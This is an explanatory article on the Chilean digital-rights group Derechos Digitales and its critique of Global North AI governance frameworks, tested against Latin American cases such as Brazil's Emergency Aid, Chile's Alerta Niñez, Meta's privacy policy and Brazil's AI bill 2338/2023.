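# Derechos Digitales' critique of Global North AI governance frameworks

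## The organisation and its argument

Derechos Digitales (Spanish for "digital rights") is a non-profit organisation that defends human rights in digital technology across Latin America. It was founded in Chile in 2005 and is still based in Santiago, with staff from more than ten countries. It first worked on access to culture and knowledge, as its co-directors, Jamila Venturini and J. Carlos Lara, recalled in a 2025 interview with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC). It later took up surveillance, privacy and governments' use of AI. The organisation has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, so it can attend UN meetings and submit statements. It also belongs to Al Sur, which AlSur's *GDC Stakeholders Consultations* (2024) describes as a consortium of 11 Latin American civil society and academic organisations. As Wahnish notes in *Anual Report 2025*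 (2026), it is also a member of the civil society council that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

Derechos Digitales' staff have argued since at least 2020 that AI rules from the Global North fit Latin American conditions poorly. (The Global North means the richer countries where most AI firms and AI rules originate; the Global South is the rest of the world.) They want binding rules that are based on human rights and written with the help of the people affected. Most of the argument is in three documents. María Paz Canales (2020) argued that ethical principles cannot replace law in *What do we talk about when we talk about AI?*, a chapter in the organisation's series on the region. Derechos Digitales' *Comments on the AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024) responded to a consultation by USAID, the United States'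 foreign aid agency. Mendes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice*, reported on a three-day workshop that the organisation and four partners held in Rio de Janeiro in August 2024. Much of the workshop report records what academics, activists and international officials said there, so it is weaker evidence of the organisation's own position than the other two documents.

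### The frameworks under criticism

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding framework from the Global North. It is risk-based, meaning that it sorts AI systems by level of risk and sets duties for each level. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives welfare benefits, may go on the market only if their providers manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and most other systems are subject to no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025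 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and welfare.

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments that adhere to them endorse five recommendations for national policy and five values, including respect for human rights, transparency and accountability. The principles are soft law, meaning they state commitments that no court can enforce. Adherents include Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru.

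The United States has relied mostly on voluntary standards, on the existing powers of federal agencies and on state laws. The best-known standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Federal policy has also changed with the president. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.

Companies have written their own codes. Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and in February 2025 dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The basic weakness of such codes is that the companies that write them can also change them.

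Derechos Digitales criticises only some of these frameworks by name. Its comments to USAID cite the principles of the OECD and of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, as examples of an ethics developed mainly by Northern actors. It also names Europe as a model that Latin American lawmakers should not mimic, but does not name the AI Act, which was still awaiting its final vote in the European Parliament. In 2020 Canales criticised the use of ethics as a substitute for law, wherever that ethics came from. She cites the OECD principles only in a footnote, alongside a similar publication from the Inter-American Development Bank, as an example of calls for ethical AI. Criticism of the American approach and the company codes is only implied. Canales notes that private bodies wrote some of the more than 80 existing sets of AI principles and guidelines, and doubts that the world needs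 more.

### The argument in four steps

The argument begins with the supply chain. In the foreword to the Rio report, Fernanda Bruno, Jamila Venturini and Paola Ricaurte list what an AI system needs besides a model: data, which is often personal; large numbers of people to sort and label it; minerals, energy and water; and public infrastructure such as power grids and telecommunications networks. They point to mines in nature reserves and on land sacred to indigenous peoples, and to the women and migrants who do much of the work in precarious conditions. A law that covers only a finished system's effects on its users addresses none of this. The finished systems also tend to come from outside the region. In its comments to USAID, the organisation warned that countries in the region risk being "mere passive consumers" of Northern technology, in markets so concentrated that people often have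 no workable alternative to a service whose privacy terms they dislike.

That picture needs some correction, partly by Derechos Digitales' own account. Venturini and Lara told APC that seeing the region as a consumer and not a producer of technology overlooks many local initiatives. *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026), the organisation's submission to the Organization of American States, describes ten AI systems in Latin American governments. It names IBM or Microsoft as supplier or partner in three of them. In another, Brazil's pandemic cash transfer, a state-owned company ran the automated selection. The region does depend on foreign suppliers, but its public agencies also build systems that harm people without foreign help.

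Local conditions change which harms matter most. Canales starts from the fact that wealth is distributed more unequally in Latin America than in any other region. Public records reflect that inequality, along with discrimination by race, gender and class. A system that learns from those records and ranks people to decide who gets services or falls under suspicion will reproduce the same inequality and discrimination. The people it ranks are also less able to refuse. In its comments to USAID, the organisation argued that someone who needs humanitarian aid such as food or shelter cannot freely consent to a face scan, because they may lose the help if they refuse. A false match or mistaken fraud alert can also cut off aid with no explanation or right of reply. The organisation therefore wanted biometric identification removed from humanitarian work altogether, not just made more accurate.

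Weak oversight makes such errors harder to correct. When Canales wrote, Bolivia and Ecuador had no legal framework for personal data, and Brazil and Paraguay had no independent authority to enforce theirs. Colombia's authority could not properly supervise public bodies, and Chile's could not supervise private ones. This part of the argument is now dated. In March 2026 Mantilla and Camacho named Honduras, Guatemala, Bolivia and Venezuela among the countries still without a data protection law, and expected new laws to take effect soon in Chile and Paraguay. They describe the gap as closing and the remaining problem as whether authorities can enforce the laws effectively against large foreign companies.

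The argument also draws on the state's own record. The Rio workshop met in a building associated with the struggle against Brazil's dictatorship, and several speakers treated surveillance as a political danger as much as a technical one. Pedro Vaca, the Inter-American Commission's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression, warned that governments could use facial recognition to control and repress dissent. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a Brazilian project that monitors the technology, said that police use of it grew rapidly under Jair Bolsonaro's government between 2019 and 2022. Mendes reports that a network of observatories that includes Nunes's centre traced the country's first arrest by facial recognition to the 2019 Carnival in Salvador. Where the police are the likely source of abuse, a rule with broad exceptions for public security fails to address the main danger.

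The organisation also argues that imported rules depend on institutions and bargaining power that Latin American states may not have. The EU can expect each member state to appoint authorities to supervise the market, and few companies would give up access to its some 450 million people, whereas Latin American countries mostly regulate individually. In its comments to USAID, the organisation complained that foreign technology companies had long told local authorities that local law did not apply to them. Mantilla and Camacho give a recent example from January 2026, when three Brazilian authorities told X to fix the faults in its chatbot, Grok, that had let users make sexualised deepfakes of women and children. X replied that its Brazilian company had no legal connection with the social network in the United States.

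Their comparison of Meta's conduct in Europe, Brazil and Colombia is more telling. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy to accommodate its AI products, and it let users in Europe refuse but not users in Latin America. Brazil's data protection authority suspended the new policy in July and lifted the suspension in August, after Meta promised Brazilians a way to object. Colombians got no such option, although Colombia, like Brazil, has a data protection law modelled on Europe's. Mantilla and Camacho attribute the difference to market size. That is plausible, but Brazil's regulator also intervened at the right moment, and one episode is not enough to separate the two causes. In either case, adopting a European-style law did not by itself secure the treatment Europeans received.

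One objection is that weak institutions are a problem for any binding law, including the kind Derechos Digitales wants. A regulator without the staff to enforce a copy of the AI Act will also struggle to enforce a home-grown statute. The organisation's partial answer is public purchasing. Its comments to USAID cite a UN Human Rights Council resolution under which states should check for harm to human rights whenever they outsource a public service or buy technology for it. As the customer, a government can write conditions into the contract, wherever the seller is based. This helps with public systems but does little about a social network or chatbot that people use directly.

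The last step in the argument concerns who writes the rules. The organisation told USAID that participation by civil society and academics had been marginal or tokenistic, both in Latin American lawmaking and in international processes. It wrote that outsiders may typically send written comments and speak for a few minutes on a draft that others have already prepared. In Rio, Venturini and her colleague Lucía Camacho reviewed the main international forums. According to Mendes, the obstacles to participation included travel costs, language, unclear procedures and closed talks between governments.

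Canales's evidence on this point concerns governments in the region more than the North, and it shows that they can design both bad and good processes themselves. Mexico opened a survey on its AI strategy for one month in 2018; of the 1,585 people who answered, 3 per cent came from the social sector. Chile's government appointed a committee of ten experts. Colombia added AI late to a digital policy it had developed within an OECD programme, after consultations that were mostly about other matters. Uruguay did much better, holding a four-stage public consultation that included companies, academics and civil society.

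The evidence supports a claim of unequal influence better than a claim of exclusion, because the Northern forums are not wholly closed. Civil society groups advanced the debate on gender and diversity inside the Global Partnership on AI, a mainly Northern initiative with links to the OECD. Derechos Digitales has a seat on the OECD's advisory council, and USAID asked for its opinion.

The organisation thinks the gaps in AI governance texts prove that it matters who wrote them. It told USAID that most AI principles overlook digital inequality, countries with fragile institutions, the outsourcing of public services, and the water that data centres consume in places such as Chile. This criticism is too sweeping for UNESCO's non-binding 2021 Recommendation, which by Mendes's own account covers effects on institutions and the environment.

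### Universal rights and binding law

Derechos Digitales calls Northern ethics "not necessarily universalizable", but it relies on universal standards in the form of human rights law. In a section titled "Ethics Is Not Enough", Canales treats ethics as a starting point, because states already have legal duties under international human rights law and their own constitutions. A person refused a benefit by an automated system needs a right to appeal and to claim compensation, and a statement of values provides neither. The organisation's position has not changed since. In March 2026 its policy director, Lara Castro, in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), again asked that international cooperation on AI stay anchored in human rights law.

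There is some tension in this argument, because human rights law also took shape in international bodies where rich countries had great influence, so Northern authorship cannot disqualify a rule. Canales distinguishes human rights law by its legal force, since states have bound themselves to the treaties. She also admits that the human rights framework is not enough to deal with social justice, and thinks it useful only if lawyers take economic, social and collective rights as seriously as individual ones. In practice, she would ask governments, companies and the development agencies that often pay for AI systems for human rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a system may affect people's rights.

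Derechos Digitales' critique includes calls for regulation. Canales wrote that technologies that deeply affect rights require legal intervention, and that this need not harm innovation. According to Wahnish, the organisation's 2025 research on regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, exposes a "false dichotomy" between regulation and innovation. Venturini and Lara told APC they want laws requiring technology corporations to put human rights and democracy above commercial interests. Views at the Rio workshop were less uniform, and Mendes also records a worry there that too much regulation could hold back innovation.

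The organisation's approach to regulation is closer to Europe's than its rhetoric suggests. Participants in Rio favoured rules based on levels of risk, especially for systems that make predictions about people, and the AI Act is built on the same idea. In its comments to USAID, the organisation rejected both laws that regulate AI in the abstract and laws about a single tool, such as chatbots. That leaves regulation by use, for instance in policing, welfare or hiring, and the AI Act's list of high-risk systems largely follows that pattern. The organisation objects to legislators who copy the list without asking which uses do the most damage in their own country and who would enforce the rules there.

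### The myth of the all-powerful machine

In 2026 Derechos Digitales applied its argument to the way AI companies talk about their products. In *Ni destructora ni salvadora* ("Neither destroyer nor saviour"), a column of 2 October, its communications officer Nicole Solano Chavarría argued that companies have moved from promising utopia to warning of apocalypse. In both stories, she said, they ask the public to believe that the technology has a will of its own and that its future is inevitable. In her view, the story of an all-powerful machine helps companies raise investors' expectations, avoid responsibility and influence regulation around the world. She wants attention to move from a "fictitious panic" about the future to the harm that AI already does, and to the people and interests behind it.

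One of her examples fits the thesis badly. For the warning that AI could end the human species, she links to a September 2026 *El País* report about an Anthropic researcher who resigned because he thought AI could kill us before 2030. His resignation over that danger is not obviously marketing for Anthropic.

Solano is right that AI is the product of human decisions, but that doesn't settle how dangerous it is. A system with no will of its own can still do damage that its makers never intended, and a warning that suits a company may also be true. The column's argument about responsibility is stronger. If people and companies decide what a system is for and when to release it, a legislator has good reason to hold them responsible for what it does, including actions they never told it to take.

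## Tests of the argument: public AI systems and laws modelled on Europe's

When an AI system harms people in Latin America, the cause may be a poorly suited foreign rule, a sound rule that was not enforced, or the lack of any rule. Four cases help distinguish these explanations. The evidence comes mainly from the submission that Mantilla and Camacho sent in March 2026 to the Inter-American Special Rapporteurship for Freedom of Expression, part of the Organization of American States. For public systems, they draw on case studies that Derechos Digitales has published since 2021. Not all of those studies found harm; the one on PretorIA, a search tool that helps Colombia's Constitutional Court select cases, found no likely damage to privacy.

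### Brazil's Emergency Aid

Brazil created Emergency Aid (*Auxílio Emergencial*) in April 2020 so that poor people could keep buying food and other basics during the COVID-19 pandemic. A state bank released the registration app on 7 April. More than 22 million people registered within a day, and payments began on 9 April. The programme eventually covered 67.8 million people, the most of any cash transfer in Brazil's history. The government could pay people so quickly because software chose the recipients. Dataprev, a state-owned technology company, checked applicants against several government databases.

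According to Mantilla and Camacho, no human supervised those decisions. People could not appeal administratively, so those who thought the software had wrongly rejected them had to go to court. Applicants had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means. This was a barrier for Indigenous people and quilombolas (members of communities descended from people who escaped slavery) in states where many of them had poor mobile coverage. Mantilla and Camacho conclude that the design ignored Brazil's digital divide, though they credit automation with reaching so many people quickly.

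Under a law like the EU AI Act, which counts welfare decisions as high-risk, the government would have had to assign trained people to oversee the system, assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, and tell applicants about it. Rejected applicants could have asked for an explanation, but any right to appeal would have had to come from national law. The Act might not have applied, however, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the database checks may have done only that. The text-message check was not AI under any definition. A careful assessment might have revealed the problem, but the Act would not have required the government to offer another way to apply.

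This supports the organisation's view that a law about AI systems does not address much of what excludes people from welfare. But it doesn't show a European rule failing in Brazil, because Brazil had no AI law. Even its general data protection law took effect only in September 2020, five months after the first payments.

A compulsory assessment would also have delayed the payments, and even a few weeks would have been serious for families who had just lost their income. An appeals process is easier to defend, since the government could have added one after the payments began.

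### Chile's Alerta Niñez

Alerta Niñez ("Childhood Alert") is a Chilean government system that scores each child's risk of suffering a violation of their rights. Local children's offices use the scores to decide whose case to take up first. The government aims to help families before harm occurs. The system's developers trained it on records from child protection and early-childhood programmes, schools and the register of households. They also used neighbourhood data on poverty and crime, so a child's score could rise because of where the family lives.

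In a 2021 study for Derechos Digitales, Valderrama found that the government's tender for the system included no basic criteria for transparency, fairness or accountability. Officials refused to release information because the system was still a "pilot". Mantilla and Camacho add that there is no public documentation of how well the models work or what effects they have, and that critics have pointed to the lack of public participation in the design. These findings show secrecy but do not show that the system wrongly flagged any particular child, which outsiders could hardly find out without that documentation.

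The AI Act would have helped with only part of this. Its high-risk list covers decisions on eligibility for essential public services but does not name systems that score children's risk of harm, so it is arguable whether this system would have counted. If it did, its developers would have had to document it, check the training data for bias and test its accuracy. Even as a pilot, it would have been regulated, because the Act generally requires developers to get a regulator's approval and the consent of the people involved before testing high-risk systems on real people. But the register entries for such tests are closed to the public unless the developer agrees to open them, so parents and journalists might still have been refused details. The Act also does not require governments to consult the families whom a system will score.

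Transparency law addresses the complaint more directly. In August 2024 Chile's Council for Transparency recommended that public bodies publish details of their automated systems, including any impact assessments, and not use technical complexity as a reason to refuse requests for information. The recommendations are not binding, and Mantilla and Camacho note that the Council has not monitored whether public bodies follow them.

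Colombia has gone further. After a ruling by its Constitutional Court in 2025, two oversight bodies issued a joint directive that requires public agencies to assess an AI system's impact before deploying it and to publish its purpose, its developer, the types of data it uses and a contact for complaints. Mantilla and Camacho still find no adequate statute on government AI anywhere in the region. But the directive shows that a Latin American country can base specific duties on its own constitutional and transparency law, without copying the AI Act.

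### Meta's privacy policy

Cases about private companies are a different test of the argument, because the countries involved did have European-style laws. In the dispute described above, Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's June 2024 privacy policy from 2 July to 30 August, citing users' consent and the protection of children. Meta eventually promised Brazilians a way to object, as it had offered Europeans, but made no such promise to Colombians.

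Mantilla and Camacho treat the two countries' laws as imitations of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but Colombia's dates from 2012, four years before the EU adopted the GDPR. The Colombian law does make prior consent the general rule, so weak wording probably wasn't the main problem. Enforcement also mattered in Europe, where in June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to.

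Brazil's success counts against the strongest version of the thesis, that European-style rules do not work in Latin America. Using a law modelled on Europe's, a young regulator won a concession from one of the world's largest companies in about two months. The case is still consistent with a narrower claim, that such a law works only if a regulator uses it and the company needs to stay in the market.

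Brazil has more than 200 million people and has shown that it will block a service. In 2024 its Supreme Court suspended the social network X, which had repeatedly disobeyed court orders, and X complied before it returned. The Meta dispute does not show whether a small country could do the same.

### Brazil's AI bill

According to Mantilla and Camacho, Latin American legislators have produced many bills since mid-2023 that replicate Europe's approach to AI. The most prominent is Brazil's bill 2338/2023, which grew out of the work of a commission of legal experts. Like the AI Act, it sorts systems by risk. The original version also gave people direct rights to know when they are dealing with AI, receive an explanation and contest a decision. Smart (2025), in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, finds that the Senate weakened some of these rights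 or folded them into general duties on companies. The Senate also added exemptions for military and non-commercial personal uses.

Derechos Digitales' main complaint is that the Senate, under pressure from large technology companies, turned compulsory assessments of a system's impact on rights into optional ones. But the Senate's text still requires an impact assessment for high-risk systems. It made only the preliminary assessment optional, in which a company works out how risky its system is. The change still matters, because a company that skips the preliminary assessment may never admit that it has to do an impact assessment.

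The lobbying was both foreign and domestic. Before the Senate vote, Brasil de Fato reported resistance from Google, Meta and Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. The pressure then moved to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In January 2026 the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had visited the Chamber's AI committee at least 83 times. Mantilla and Camacho say that several members later took softer positions, for example on the use of AI in surveillance and public security.

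The number of visits shows that the companies had plenty of access, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Lobbyists may have gone to members who already agreed with them, and Mantilla and Camacho give no figure for visits by civil society groups. The visits also came too late to explain what the Senate did in 2024. The organisation's complaint about access is still reasonable, because Brazil has no clear rules on lobbying and outsiders cannot easily trace what a company asked for and got.

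Brazil held open debates, including 12 public hearings in the Chamber between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). By contrast, AlSur called civil society's effective participation in AI lawmaking "null" in Peru, Mexico and Colombia, as Observacom reports. Hearings do not guarantee influence, however. Research by Derechos Digitales staff on Brazil's earlier commission of experts found that the private sector, especially large technology companies, dominated its discussions, and that the pace was too fast for groups with no experience of such processes.

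The bill is still not law. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The Chamber committee's rapporteur promised a vote before the recess at the end of 2025, but Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that the committee ended the year without one. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote again. Lins (2026) reported that deputies were still drafting their text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Any changes the Chamber makes will have to go back to the Senate.

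In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) counted 37 proposals attached to the bill at the start of October. On 3 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget, Grandi reported in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (2026).

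Nobody can yet say whether this law suits Brazil or whether the government can enforce it. The bill's history does show that national legislators can remove protections from a European-style text before it reaches a regulator. It also puts Derechos Digitales in an awkward position, because in defending compulsory assessments the organisation was partly defending the European model. The AI Act requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights.

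### Scattered laws and borrowed language

Derechos Digitales widened the comparison on 13 October 2026 with *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región* ("Where AI regulation in the region is heading"), a study of recent lawmaking in Brazil, Colombia and Peru. It finds that general AI bills stall or shrink while governments pass scattered laws in reaction to particular problems. It also finds that legislators neglect subjects such as disinformation, gender-based violence that uses technology, and the energy and water that data centres consume. *Regulación de la IA en América Latina* (Rizzo, 2026) reports that the study attributes the stalling to lobbying by large technology companies and to geopolitical tensions.

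Brazil, Colombia and Peru, the three countries in the study, account for 54 per cent of the region's AI rules and draft rules recorded by Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a research project at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes. By 3 July 2026 the project had recorded 716 in 23 countries and territories, including 212 in Brazil, 101 in Colombia and 73 in Peru. But the study leaves out Mexico, which had 126, Argentina, which had 95, and Chile, whose government has proposed one of the more carefully adapted bills.

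Scattered laws aren't always worse for rights, because some of the protections that Derechos Digitales wants may become law sooner through them. In June 2026, while bill 2338 was pending, a committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved a separate bill on consumers and AI. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill includes audits for discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions.

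Smart, a researcher at Anglia Ruskin University in Britain, provides the best outside check on the claim that Latin American lawmakers copy. He searched official databases for AI bills up to January 2025 and closely compared those of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru. His criteria included whether each bill mentioned human rights or the environment and whether it let people contest automated decisions. He found that many bills repeat the language of the AI Act, the OECD and UNESCO with little adaptation to local law or institutions. Peru had the most bills of the four, with 17, but most were short and vague, with no means of enforcement. None of Argentina's 14 set out a systematic way for people to challenge an algorithm's decision.

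Smart also found ideas that legislators had not simply borrowed. Chile's 2024 government bill treats systems that could harm the environment as high-risk. All four countries have proposed or passed laws against AI-enabled abuse of women, such as sexual deepfakes, a subject that he says most Northern AI rules neglect. In April 2025 Brazil raised the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI.

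This seems to conflict with Derechos Digitales' finding that gender-based violence is a neglected subject. Both can be true if the neglected areas are prevention and support for victims, because Smart says these laws mostly just punish offenders.

His comparison is limited evidence. He generally read bills as their sponsors introduced them, so it shows little about what legislatures later did with the borrowed text. Most of the bills were not law, so he could not test how they work in practice. He also starts from the view, much as Derechos Digitales does, that the region depends on foreign technology and rules.

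### Is the European model worth adapting?

Business critics object instead that European-style rules cost too much. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, argued that bill 2338 is meant to give companies predictability but could do the opposite. Some members of the Chamber's committee also worry that strict rules would drive away investment. The concern is plausible for small companies, because classifying, documenting and assessing a system takes lawyers and engineers, whom Google can afford more easily than a start-up in Recife can. But Brazil has not yet applied these rules, so any estimate of the cost is a guess.

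The business critics and Derechos Digitales both think that rules written for Europe may not suit Latin American conditions. But the critics want lighter duties, while Derechos Digitales wants stronger duties aimed at local harms. Making impact assessments optional would satisfy the critics' demand but defeat the organisation's.

There is also a good case for using the European model as a base. It gives a small legislature a tested list of dangerous uses to start from, and companies that already follow similar rules in Europe have less reason to say they cannot comply elsewhere. The main weakness of risk-based rules also appears outside Latin America. *Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025) reviewed AI rules around the world and found that most centre on risk, while human rights often come second.

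Chile's government bill is probably the best example of adaptation. It keeps Europe's risk levels but adds environmental harm and asks developers to consider a system's long-term effects on democracy and nature. But Smart finds that the bill treats explanation and the chance to contest decisions as technical requirements for the system. People harmed by the system would be better off with a right they could enforce themselves.

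## UNESCO's ethics work and the 2023 Santiago Declaration

Latin American governments and Derechos Digitales have been willing to build on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation is soft law, like the OECD's principles, but has wider backing in the region because every Latin American country belonged to UNESCO at the time.

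### What UNESCO asks of governments

A group of experts wrote the first draft in the spring of 2020, and UNESCO consulted on it from June to August. UNESCO received more than 800 online responses, and over 500 people joined regional meetings. Member states then negotiated the final version.

The Recommendation sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The values are human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. The principles include proportionality, privacy, human oversight and transparency. Under the policy areas, UNESCO asks governments to protect personal data and set up procedures to assess AI systems, among other measures. UNESCO also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance in the text, as The Standard CIO's *UNESCO difunde estándar ético global para la IA* (2021) reported. The EU backs its own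 ban on social scoring with fines, whereas UNESCO has to rely on each government to pass a law.

UNESCO has since published two tools to help governments follow the text. One, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, assesses a whole country. Local researchers answer a long questionnaire about its laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. They also consult officials, companies, academics and civil society, and the result is a public report with non-binding recommendations. By November 2024, six countries in the region had presented their reports and four more were about to, according to slides from UNESCO (2025).

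The second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, examines a single AI system and who it might harm. This is closer to the human rights impact assessments that Derechos Digitales wants. A readiness report can show that a country has no rules on automated welfare decisions, but not whether a particular welfare system is turning away people who qualify.

Derechos Digitales' column *Artificial intelligence 2021* (January 2022) called the Recommendation "a great start" but not enough. The organisation was particularly worried that UNESCO had made the human rights assessment one element of the ethical assessment. It thought this was the wrong way round, because human rights assessments are broader and deeper, and the UN already recommends them to companies. The danger is that an agency completes an ethics questionnaire and treats people's rights as one item on it.

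The column also argued that an ethical analysis may weigh a harm against the benefits, while human rights law starts from the idea that some harms are unacceptable. The difference matters for uses such as facial recognition in the street, where a government can usually point to a crime that the cameras helped solve. But the contrast is slightly overstated, since the Recommendation itself relies on human rights law and opposes some uses outright.

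The Al Sur consortium was more positive. In an April 2023 submission to the UN, it called the Recommendation "a key reference in advancing contextually-sensitive regulation on AI" and wanted further agreements to build on it (Al Sur, 2023). Derechos Digitales has not praised the OECD's principles or the AI Act in such terms. Yet in its comments to USAID a year later, Derechos Digitales counted UNESCO's principles among the Northern ones.

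These two positions are hard to reconcile. Al Sur's text represents all its members, which may explain part of the difference. Campaigners also have a practical reason to use a text whose authorship they dislike. Latin American governments have already approved it, so campaigners can hold them to it.

### Derechos Digitales' submissions to UNESCO

Derechos Digitales appears not to have published a response to the 2020 draft. Global Partners Digital (2021), which has published research with Derechos Digitales, responded by asking for human rights to feature throughout the text, and later judged the revised draft an improvement. UNESCO consulted again in August and September 2024 on a paper describing nine approaches to AI regulation, as ANSI's *Feedback Sought* (2024) announced. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, replied that no single approach would be enough and that regulators should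 act to prevent harm even when it is uncertain. Derechos Digitales seems not to have published a reply to that paper either.

Derechos Digitales' detailed submissions concern a related subject, UNESCO's guidelines on regulating social networks and other digital platforms. UNESCO invited the organisation to a closed regional consultation in November 2022. A public consultation opened just before the end-of-year holidays, with a draft available only in English and French and a deadline of 20 January 2023. Derechos Digitales' column *UNESCO* (2023), published on the day of the deadline, complained that there was little or no information about the experts involved. It urged UNESCO not to approve any document at its Paris conference that February.

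Canales, de Souza and Lara (2023), in *Derechos Digitales' comments to the UNESCO Guidance for regulating digital platforms*, also objected to the draft's substance. They argued that it trusted states too much, given how fragile institutions are in many countries of the Global South. The draft dealt less with governments that order platforms to remove posts or hand over users' data than with the platforms themselves. On AI, they asked that people supervise automated moderation and that users be able to request a human review. They also wanted platforms not to rely entirely on software to remove posts or suspend accounts, except in emergencies or for things like spam.

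By June 2023 UNESCO was on the fourth draft of its guidelines. In *Derechos Digitales' comments to the UNESCO's "Guidelines for a multistakeholder approach"*, Lara (2023) asked for a document based on principles, with more detail only where there was consensus. Lara also wanted an assessment of how the guidelines might affect human rights, and a draft that said platforms "must", rather than "should", adhere to human rights standards.

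Derechos Digitales finds principles too weak for AI, but it asks for principles in international guidance on online speech because more detailed guidance could encourage governments to censor or give them an excuse to. A binding rule on automated welfare decisions, by contrast, restrains the state. The organisation's support for regulation therefore depends partly on whose power a rule would limit.

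UNESCO gave Derechos Digitales some of what it wanted. UNESCO did not finish the guidelines at the February conference, and Lara credited it with a "commendable effort" to open up the discussion. The foreword to the final version, published later in 2023, uses the words "principles" and "governance" of platforms in place of the June draft's "regulating". Many other groups had criticised the drafts, so the change cannot be credited to Derechos Digitales alone.

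Other requests had less effect. Lara complained that UNESCO had not taken up feedback on the previous draft. Lara had also objected that "Platforms conduct human rights due diligence" describes an action rather than a principle, but UNESCO kept those words as the heading of Principle 1.

### The Santiago Declaration

On 23 and 24 October 2023, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago and adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), a non-binding statement on ethical AI. Mediabanco (2023) reported that 18 countries were represented at the opening, along with companies, academics, members of parliament and civil society. The declaration has no list of signatories, but Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports that 20 countries signed it.

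Much of what the governments said about regional conditions closely resembles Derechos Digitales' own critique. The governments noted that developing countries have been absent from or poorly represented in global decisions about technology. They wanted AI designed for and with the region's people, who should not be valued merely as producers of raw data or low-paid labelling work. They also warned that AI could deepen inequality within and between countries.

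The footnotes trace the complaint about representation to a UN Secretary-General's report, and the remark about data labelling to a March 2023 declaration by AI researchers in Montevideo. By 2023, then, the critique had spread beyond digital rights groups and was common in the region. But the governments did not object to UNESCO's ethics, which they called, together with human rights law, a "universally accepted" and fair framework.

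The commitments are much weaker than the diagnosis. Derechos Digitales wants binding duties, but the signatories agreed only to start analysing, with no deadline, whether they need new laws, and to balance controlling risks against promoting innovation.

On prior assessment, the governments promised to take UNESCO's two tools into account. They described checks for harmful effects as a minimum ethical standard, to be applied according to each country's laws. Six months earlier, Al Sur had asked for mandatory human rights impact assessments before anyone develops, buys or deploys an AI system. The declaration does not require a ministry to assess a system before or after buying it.

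The declaration comes closest to Al Sur's proposals on participation. The governments committed to involving companies, academics and civil society in designing and carrying out AI policy. They did not adopt the measures Al Sur had proposed to help people with little money or internet access take part, such as offline consultations and special efforts to include marginalised groups.

The declaration is weakest on remedies. It mentions repairing harm but gives nobody a right to appeal or claim compensation. A family wrongly denied Brazil's Emergency Aid by software could not have used it to do either.

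The most concrete decision was to set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The governments chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each government promised to name a contact person. They also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, to support the group for two years. The council would aim to build governments' capacities, and the declaration gives it no power to supervise governments.

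Derechos Digitales appears to have published no statement on the summit, even though it took place in the organisation's home city. Its general demands can be compared with the declaration, but they are not an assessment of it.

### From Cartagena to Santo Domingo

Ministers from the region adopted another declaration in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024. The second summit in the Santiago series followed in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October. UNESCO's slides describe the series as a forum of more than 20 countries that sets priorities for the region, exchanges good practice and prepares a joint position for global talks. This cooperation is useful for small governments, but it creates no legal duties.

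The third summit took place in Santo Domingo in June 2026. Civil society prepared for it more formally than it seems to have done for the first. Globethics (2026), an international ethics network, gathered the views of 30 civil society and academic organisations from ten countries, along with some regional and international groups. It used a survey, a webinar on 19 June and a meeting on 24 June that was part of the summit. The webinar was only five days before the meeting, so the organisations had little time to change anything governments had already negotiated.

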